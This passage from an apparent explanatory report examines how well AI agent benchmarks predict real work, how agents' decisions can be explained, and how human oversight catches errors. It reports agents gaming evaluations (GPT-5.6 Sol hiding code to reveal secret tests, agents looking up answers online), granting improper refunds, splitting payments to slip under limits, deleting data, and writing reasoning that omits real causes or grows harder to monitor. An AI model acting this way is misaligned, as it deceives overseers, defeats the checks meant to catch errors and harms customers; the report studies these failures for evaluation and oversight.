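The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted the models' scores for this, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would get a score of 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

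The models may still be able to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without some of the automatic checks they usually have. In practice, a rejected change might need only a short comment and a second attempt, but writing that comment takes some of the maintainer's time.

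In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The benchmark's tasks are different from METR's, so the two results can't be used to measure how much models have improved.

### Why test scores run ahead of real work

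Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its time-horizon tasks and real ones. A program can score every test task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few have serious consequences for a mistake. An agent that writes faulty code in a test can usually run it, see the error and try again, but the refund agent can't do that with a payment.

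Witkin concludes that people can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many office workers. That is too strong, at least for software and AI research, because agents' success on OpenAI's real research tasks rose in the same year as scores on METR's tests. But the list still explains why a score on METR's tests cannot simply be applied to a different job.

Test tasks also need little background knowledge. METR designs its tasks so that a skilled person who is new to the project can do them from the written instructions, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project could be much faster. An experienced refund clerk may know that one courier often marks parcels as delivered a day early, but because nobody has written this down, the agent will reject some valid claims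 until somebody tells it.

Narrow tests can miss faults that appear only when the parts of a program work together. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark from the company Weco AI, measures this by having an agent build a program from a specification. The agent can see tests of each feature while it works, but a second set of tests, which combines the features, is hidden. For a database, the visible tests might check separately whether the program can select records, join tables and group results, while a hidden test requires all three in one query. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap", though an agent could also produce a gap without gaming the tests, by writing features that work alone but not together.

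Some agents get the right answer without doing the task. In METR's 2025 study, the agent several times found the human solution on the public website that hosts the project's code, and METR had to exclude those runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a larger study of nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs. The researchers used language models to help search the traces from four of the benchmarks, and discovered that some agents had found the answers by looking up the benchmark online. Test data had also leaked into one of the customer service scaffolds, and the researchers discarded its results after paying for the runs.

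Researchers also found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that only counts successes gives this error the same score as giving up on the task, but in real use an airline would have to refund the customer and explain what had happened.

Newer models can find more inventive shortcuts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with its standard scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The runs with cheating made the model's time horizon so uncertain. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in a test isn't a fixed property of the model.

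Finally, the systems around an agent change after the test. While Kapoor and colleagues were running their evaluations, OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models, and several scaffolds stopped working. The researchers also found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name. A shop could test its refund agent in March and have a different agent by June without changing anything itself.

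### Do agents save developers time?

METR has run randomised trials to try to measure how AI tools affect the time work takes. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks they wanted to do in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each one. One of the projects was jsdom, which tries to reproduce most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. Across the trial's 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

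The result surprised METR, because the best models could already solve around half of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. METR's two grading studies offer a partial explanation, since developers still have to read and fix code that works but isn't acceptable. The developers in the study also knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and they now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

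METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, and another completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

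The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR believes the true saving is larger than it measured. That seems right, but these data don't show how much larger. Developers also found it hard to record their hours, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. A task can take longer from start to finish but require less of the developer's attention, which a trial that times single tasks can easily miss.

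Asking people how much faster they work gives much bigger numbers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. But respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The comparison is imperfect, because the trial measured speed rather than value and its developers may not be typical. Still, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how far such impressions had differed from measured times.

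### Whole projects and open-ended research

Most coding benchmarks consist of short tasks, while an office worker's project may take weeks. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the research centre Berkeley RDI, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations that don't involve physical work. The tasks come from projects that experts have completed, and each would take a person hours to weeks. The agent can click through ordinary programs as well as write code.

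According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fully passed 30.6% of the 152 tasks in the benchmark's main set in July. Its average score was higher, at 53.6 out of 100, because tasks can earn partial credit. If a full pass is worth 100 points, the model averaged about 33 on the tasks it did not pass. Nobody can tell from that score whether the partial work is a useful start or would take longer to fix than to redo.

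Agents' Last Exam is closer to real work than SWE-bench Verified, but it still measures demonstrated performance. The expert who contributes a task also writes a model answer and a marking scheme, which a program uses to grade the agent's work without a human judge. This makes the results repeatable, but the expert has to decide in advance what good work will look like, which is hard when finding that out is part of the job.

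*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two research questions that people had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the study does separate building an experiment from judging whether its result is worth anything, two skills that a coding benchmark tends to combine.

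The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget. METR tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, though it stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

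Six models then tried to improve on one of the contest's recent records, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR checked carefully and found that their gains came from random variation between training runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. A company that skipped the careful check would have paid for two improvements that did not exist, so the cost of using an agent should include the cost of checking its work.

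### Inside the AI companies

The companies that develop the models have the most experience of using them, and some now publish figures on their own work. OpenAI reports that agents working unaided succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Its success rates come from tasks that researchers wanted done, so they are closer to operational performance than any benchmark score.

Success rates in real work are an incomplete measure of an agent's ability because researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in those choices. People who learn what an agent is good at will give it more of that work, which raises its success rate without any change in the model. The company still benefits, but part of the gain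 comes from the researchers' skill in delegating.

The word "unaided" also makes a large difference to the success rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier figures for January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Counting only the successes without help would therefore have cut the success rate by more than half.

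Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives estimated success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review before anyone builds on it. According to Infobae, the researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's main training stage credited people with all of the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a few months later, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent with important insights.

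OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. OpenAI asked them in separate questions how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would pay for 16 hours of work at the rate METR assumed for the speedrun. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. But an agent that fails half of its long tasks can still be worth having if its users are experts who quickly recognise a bad result.

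Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress. A person can direct every change without typing any code, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much an agent does alone. Some of the people involved in the 88% of changes may have been stating a preference or adding a detail, so that figure is not a failure rate.

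At Anthropic, by contrast, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress, according to a heavily redacted METR study from November that Newsroom America mentions. The three figures measure slightly different things, so the difference could be real, or it could come from how each company defines progress.

### When tests understate agents

A low score can also be the fault of the test. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers by running the papers' code. Princeton University's *HAL*, the website for Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, lists 51.1% as the best score with CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 achieved that score at a cost of $412. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77.8% for $87 using the Claude Code scaffold. After the researchers corrected grading errors by hand, its score rose to 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark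 solved.

Correcting the grading alone added almost 18 points. The rest of the increase came from a newer model and a better scaffold together, but the researchers report that the scaffold made a drastic difference to Claude Opus 4.5's performance. Anyone who had tried that model only with the older scaffold would have underestimated what it could do. Re-marking failures can only raise a score, so a corrected figure is fair only if someone has also checked for undeserved passes.

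Almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks contained errors, so even a perfect agent might have scored badly on the full set. Coding benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI explains that most of their tasks come from public projects, where people often settled the details in long discussions. A task's written description may therefore leave out something the tests require. The tests can also reject a solution that works, because a developer wrote them to check a different one.

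How often tests reject good code varies between benchmarks. In METR's study, maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a change for only one of the 27 problems. The tests in that sample were much more likely to pass unacceptable code than to reject good code. However, the sample was small and came from three projects, and OpenAI's audits found more trouble elsewhere.

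Settings and instructions can also lower an agent's score. Kapoor and colleagues found that telling models to reason for longer reduced their accuracy in most of the comparisons. One benchmark instructs agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but didn't give it because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence. The benchmark counted this as a failure. A shop might prefer such an agent if it passed the case to a clerk instead of leaving the customer without a reply.

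In real work, an agent can also get help that tests usually rule out. A user can answer a question, supply a missing file or ask for a second version. An agent that would fail a task alone may finish it after one sentence of advice, which might take the user only a minute to write. Agents can therefore perform better in real work than on tests, as well as worse.

### Is the gap closing?

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. He compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied.

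The size of the gap is hard to judge, because the two sources probably measure time differently. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11 hours in METR's tests in June, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half of the time on tasks of two to four hours in October. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person who is new to the task would take, while OpenAI presumably uses the time its own researchers would take. If the newcomer takes three times as long as the researcher, for example, METR's 11 hours correspond to less than four of OpenAI's, and most of the difference disappears. A smaller factor would leave a real gap, and OpenAI's tasks are also messier.

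Naam's claim about growth rests on four months of data from one company, whose researchers may have changed what they delegated during that time. METR's study of maintainers covers a longer period but is inconclusive. Across its five models, the share of changes that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

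Agents are clearly improving at fixed kinds of work. CORE-Bench went from half solved to solved, and maintainers objected less to code written by later models in METR's study. In the NanoGPT contest, newer models made small but real improvements, while older ones had produced only noise. Work whose quality nobody can specify in advance remains difficult. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a leader of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, told *MIT Technology Review* he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's new open-ended tasks.

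People also give better agents harder work. In March, OpenAI's agents failed 77% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they failed 65% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. A researcher who doubled the length of the tasks she delegated would have seen her agent fail less often. But if she had to redo each failed task from scratch, she would have spent an average of about 3.9 hours per delegated task doing so, up from 2.3. Per hour of delegated work, the time she spent redoing failed tasks would have fallen from 46 minutes to 39.

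## Explaining what an agent did and why

A researcher can fix an agent's failed task by redoing it, but the agent may fail the same way again unless somebody finds out why. One premise of the argument for oversight is that nobody can dependably find this out. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an explanation, because people use the word for at least five different things.

### Five kinds of explanation

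Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for her money back 20 days after her kettle arrived. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, so it owes her a refund. But the kettle took two weeks to reach her, and the agent counts 34 days from the order date and refuses. Her customer record also contains a clerk's note that she often returns things. When the shop runs the same request without the note, the agent counts from the delivery date and pays.

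| Kind of explanation | In this case | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of actions | The agent opened the order, the refund rules and the customer's record, then sent a refusal | What the agent did and what information it had | Which information mattered |
| The agent's own account | "You missed the return deadline" | The reason the agent offers | Whether that reason produced the refusal |
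| Written reasoning | "Ordered 34 days ago, limit is 30, so refuse" | The wrong starting date | The effect of the note |
| Account of the computation inside the model | How the note changed the model's internal activity and its choice of date | In principle, the real causes | Whether the refusal was fair under the shop's rules |
| Justification the customer can contest | The rule, both dates and a way to appeal | Enough for her to find the mistake | How the agent reached its decision |

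The trace is the most dependable of the five because the scaffold records it as the agent works. It shows that the agent opened the customer's record, but not whether the note affected the decision.

The model writes its reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before it acts, so the reasoning can influence the action. The agent's own account comes afterwards. When asked to explain itself, the model may simply build a plausible story from the trace, as any other reader could. The PocketOS agent's explanation of the deleted database was also given after the fact.

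A justification lets the customer compare the decision with the shop's rules, so it can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the agent reached the decision. The refusal email is a poor justification because it doesn't give the date the agent counted from. If it did, the customer could point out the mistake at once.

### Does the reasoning match the decision?

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced a decision. Researchers test for this by changing one factor, seeing whether the decision changes, and then checking whether the reasoning mentioned that factor.

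The shop could run the kettle request 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. Suppose the agent refuses 24 times with the note and 3 times without. The note clearly matters, so if the agent's reasoning mentions it in only 2 of the 24 refusals, the reasoning is mostly unfaithful on this point. The test can't show which refusals the note caused, since about three of the 24 would probably have happened anyway. It also covers only the factors somebody thinks to change.

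Most published tests add a hint, in the form of a suggested answer, to an exam question. If the model switches to that answer, its reasoning should mention the hint. In the best-known early study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

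Later results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a 2026 test by Young of 12 openly downloadable models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. In another experiment, training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Faithfulness also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

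The results also depend on how researchers read the reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions agents stated in their reasoning with what the agents then did. The mismatch rate differed about tenfold between a simple search for key phrases and a method that used an explicit tag for the decision. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the higher figures from 2026 don't establish that models have become more faithful since 2025.

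Hints are also an artificial kind of influence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary use. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B was given a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range for the function's output. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The original names had misled the model by suggesting a range that the arithmetic did not produce.

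Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. This standard is practical because it doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2, so a shop could afford one for a disputed refusal. In models that write out their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from that reasoning.

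For the newest models, much of the evidence comes from the developers' own assessments. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects these up to October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it described the model's reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

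Davies and Bearman recommend that developers disclose five things: whether outsiders can inspect the reasoning and the model's basic design, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses, and how much reading the reasoning helps compared with watching actions alone. None of the three companies reports all five. Most of the tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them or compare the companies. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested, so their reasoning in tests may differ from their reasoning in real use.

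A model's written reasoning can help a supervisor even when it is incomplete. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents that targeted Hugging Face if it had been running. In Epoch's test, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it was fishing for better results, and a supervisor who reads an admission like that doesn't need a full account of the model's motives. But if developers penalise a model for writing such admissions, they may teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

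### What traces reveal that scores hide

A trace can be useful even if it doesn't include the agent's reasoning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should study traces systematically, because a pass or fail mark can hide a shortcut, a faulty test or a dangerous action.

The researchers tried this on the airline tasks in τ-bench with 13 models. They began with tasks that agents almost never passed, especially those on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Language models then read each trace alongside the official answer, but without the grade, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers checked the results by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The official answer did not fit the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database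 or the grading had errors in another eight.

Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents had scored below 2% on the faulty tasks. Dropping any set of very hard tasks would raise the average, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. The hand checks are better evidence, and another research team had already found many of the same faults.

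The traces also revealed a weakness that did not show in the benchmark scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent for something the policy did not allow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade about four times as often. Although both models are now old, the comparison shows why a shop should read how an agent handled its most stubborn customers before letting the agent pay out money.

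The volume of text makes agents' records hard to review. Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard alone produced 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of model records, so language models have to do most of the reading, and they make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues argue, however, that checking a record for one specified behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps.

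That seems right for well-defined questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested models that classify failures in software tasks, for example by whether the agent or the task was at fault. The best one could run code and tests as well as read the trace. Its agreement with people was 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 between people. But it is much easier to tell from a trace whether an agent issued a refund that the policy forbids than why it did so. Kirgis and colleagues themselves advise against making causal claims without an experiment.

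### Which step caused the failure?

*Failure attribution* is the task of finding the step, or the agent in a team, that caused a run to fail. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task with 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

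In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. Another made the decisive error at step 16, when it overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table. The team didn't give its wrong answer, five instead of six, until step 19.

According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), the original methods identified the exact step that caused the failure in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. Later methods did better. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures that its developers had replayed or deliberately caused, and the model beat much larger general ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map how each step used information from earlier steps before choosing the one at fault. This found the exact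 step in 52.7% of runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the whole run at once. Reading the whole run at once did come within three steps of the labelled one in 68.5% of runs, which might be close enough for a programmer who knows the system.

Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failures. Its developers replayed the opening steps of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so they knew where the run went wrong. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs.

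Inserted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, however. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. The agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's developers had inserted the errors. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the runs and found only 56% to 59% of the errors. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but they had learned this quirk of the benchmark, and their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error.

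Naagarajan and Streif found another shortcut. Always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the test sets they examined. Many agents fail by giving up too early, and by convention the last step is then labeled as the mistake. When the researchers replayed 596 failed customer-service runs, only 66 contained a step that made the correct result impossible. In the others, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped. Looking for one fatal step in such a run makes little sense, and it is more useful to ask why the agent stopped.

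### Replaying a run with one change

A more basic problem is that something in a trace may accompany a failure without causing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite a study which found that common failures in teams of agents, such as not checking results, were also frequent in successful runs. They argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in a run's history should restore the run to that point, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue.

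Such experiments can reveal causes that a reader would probably miss. In one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers gave models identically worded wrong claims, either as part of their own reasoning or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory file. The models corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they seemed to come from elsewhere.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used replay to test how well models diagnose failures. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from small models working in the simulated back office of an online shop. Thirteen models each read the failed runs and, for each run, chose one step to change and a replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. The score was the success rate after the replacement minus the success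 rate when the agent repeated its original action.

Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points, and the smallest gain was 32.3 points. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable, and the Claude models ran below their highest setting. Current models can therefore repair about half of these failures with one action when a wrong guess has no consequences.

One run shows why identifying a single "decisive step" can be misleading. A customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent's final email to him was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five without the change. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none without the change. Both changes helped,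 but a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked one of them wrong.

A model that diagnoses finished runs well won't necessarily supervise live ones well. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs live and replace one action, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs, but by only 30.6 points when it watched them live. In the live runs, it often stepped in early to make the agent read something, and the agent could still make its mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests.

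Replay also has practical limits. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. The restored copies always matched one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 cases when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 cases when 20% did. The saved files had omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence, and adding it fixed the problem. A shop would face harder obstacles, because it can't unsend an email or undo what a customer has since done. It would need a simulated copy of its systems, and if it rents a model over the internet, it may not be able to make the model repeat its output exactly.

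### What interpretability adds

*Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. In theory, this could reveal that the clerk's note changed the agent's decision even if the agent never mentioned it.

The clearest result so far for whole agent runs is a warning signal. Naagarajan and Streif recorded a model's activations just before each action, measured how far they were from the average in successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step. These scores separated failed runs from successful ones with a discrimination of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Counting the steps gave 0.72, and comparing the text gave 0.55. For failures in which no tool had reported an error, the discrimination of the activation scores fell to 0.62. A shop could use such scores to decide which runs a clerk should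 read first, but a high score shows only that a run was unusual, not what caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool that describe a model's activations in words. One answers questions about activations, another describes each activation in a sentence, and the third breaks it down into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone at predicting whether a given change to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of the cases in which the change mattered.

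The tools have still helped in earlier experiments in which researchers had trained a model to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that alter activations and observe the effect, and they mostly used conversations with two fairly small models. An agent run is usually longer, and its outcome may depend on a file the agent read a hundred steps earlier. Neither study comes close to fully explaining why a run ended as it did, and most companies that use closed models can't see the activations anyway.

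### Can reliability replace explanation?

If good explanations are this hard to get, perhaps oversight can do without them. People also often give unfaithful reasons. A clerk might refuse the kettle refund because the customer was rude, yet sincerely believe that the deadline was the reason. Shops handle this by checking decisions against the rules and letting customers appeal. The reason to demand more of an agent than of the clerk is that a flaw in the agent can affect every request it handles. The agent is also easier to investigate, because the shop can give it the same request 60 times, while a clerk would remember the first one.

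Doctors knew from experience that aspirin relieves pain, and they prescribed it for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it does so. An agent with a long enough record of correct refunds might deserve the same trust. But unlike aspirin, the agent changes whenever the shop updates its model, rules or tools, and its earlier record then counts for much less.

An agent can also fix a problem without understanding it. The agents in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) experimented on simulated biological networks, each with a hidden fault. They could restore healthy behaviour in networks whose fault they failed to identify, even when their own records contained the evidence they needed. The study compares this to relieving symptoms without treating the disease.

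The kettle case has the same difficulty. The shop can correct the refusal by paying the customer, even if it doesn't know the cause. To prevent the next mistake, it might tell the agent to count from the delivery date. That would fix the error in the written reasoning, but the agent might still refuse customers with a note on their record and give some other reason. If the shop knew about the note's effect, it could hide such notes from the agent and run the old requests again.

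To contest the decision, the customer needs only the rule, the dates and someone with the power to reverse the refusal. The note's effect makes no difference to her claim. But she can't tell from her own case that the agent treats customers with notes more harshly. The shop would have to compare many cases to find that out. Some laws also give people a right to an explanation, whether or not they need one to win their case.

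The best reason to look for causes is that they help predict new cases. The shop can't tell from a 95% success rate on last month's requests what will happen when clerks start adding notes to more records. If the shop knows that notes cause refusals, it can expect more refusals and send the requests with notes on their records to a person. A measured success rate is enough for prediction only while the requests, the records and the agent stay much as they were.

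Different oversight jobs need different amounts of explanation. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A clerk approving one refund needs to see the order, the refund rule and the amount. An investigator trying to prevent a repeat failure needs to know what caused it. At present, the most dependable way to find the cause is to replay the run with one thing changed.

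When a run can't be replayed, someone has to judge from the trace what went wrong, and judges seldom agree. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the three main AI judges gave the same answer for only 3 of 57 runs. A human annotator was not clearly dependable either. The researchers tested ten of the steps the annotator had blamed, and at five of them the agent's chance of success had not dropped.

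## Human oversight: what it takes and how many errors it catches

Human oversight is justified only if reviewers catch enough of an agent's failures at an acceptable cost. A clerk who reviews an agent's refunds, for example, protects the shop only if she stops some of the wrong ones. In several 2026 experiments, people caught between about 9% and about 60% of the problems, depending on what they had to review.

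### Four forms of oversight

Human oversight means any arrangement that lets a person understand, approve, interrupt, correct or reverse what an agent does. It takes four main forms, which differ in when the person gets involved.

| Form | With the refund agent | What it can prevent | What most often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The clerk clicks before every payment | That payment | She stops reading the prompts |
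| Approval of a plan | The clerk reads how the agent intends to handle 50 refunds before it starts | A wrong approach | The plan looks sensible but the agent carries it out badly |
| Live monitoring | The clerk watches payments go out and can press stop | The remaining payments | The agent acts faster than she can read |
| Later audit | The clerk checks a sample of last week's refunds | The same mistake next week | The money has already gone |

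In all four, the clerk needs information, time, skill and authority, and somebody must still be able to stop or undo the action. A prompt that reads "Pay $42 to account 7731?" doesn't show whether the customer is owed the money. If she gets 300 such prompts before lunch, she has no time to look it up. A new clerk may not know the rule for gift cards, and a clerk whose manager complains about every delay has formal authority to refuse but can't use it in practice. If the money has already moved, she can no longer stop the payment.

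People who oversee agents often lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the tool approve everything automatically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever the script contains.

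Sometimes no single prompt could contain the information a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action she is judging. If the refund agent splits a $90 refund into two $45 payments to get under its $50 limit, the clerk sees two ordinary requests. To notice the split, she would have to remember the first request when she reads the second.

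### A reviewer who approves every prompt

Suppose a clerk approves all 500 payments an agent proposes in a week. She may have compared each one with the order and found nothing wrong because the agent made no mistakes, or she may have clicked 500 times without reading. Her approval rate is 100% either way, so her manager can't tell from it whether she checked the payments.

The clerk's approvals provide oversight only if she would refuse a wrong payment. Her manager could test this by adding a few wrong payments to the queue, with transfers disabled, and counting how many she stops. If she stops none, the shop has no oversight, but that doesn't mean she is lazy. A more diligent clerk would do no better if the prompts left out the order details or arrived faster than anyone could check them.

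Repeated approvals can also mislead the people who design agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may keep approving because they are tired or facing a deadline, not because they trust the agent more. A tool that learns from these approvals to stop asking could do so for users who never meant to give it more freedom.

### Anthropic's permission study

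In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment much like the manager's test. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked.

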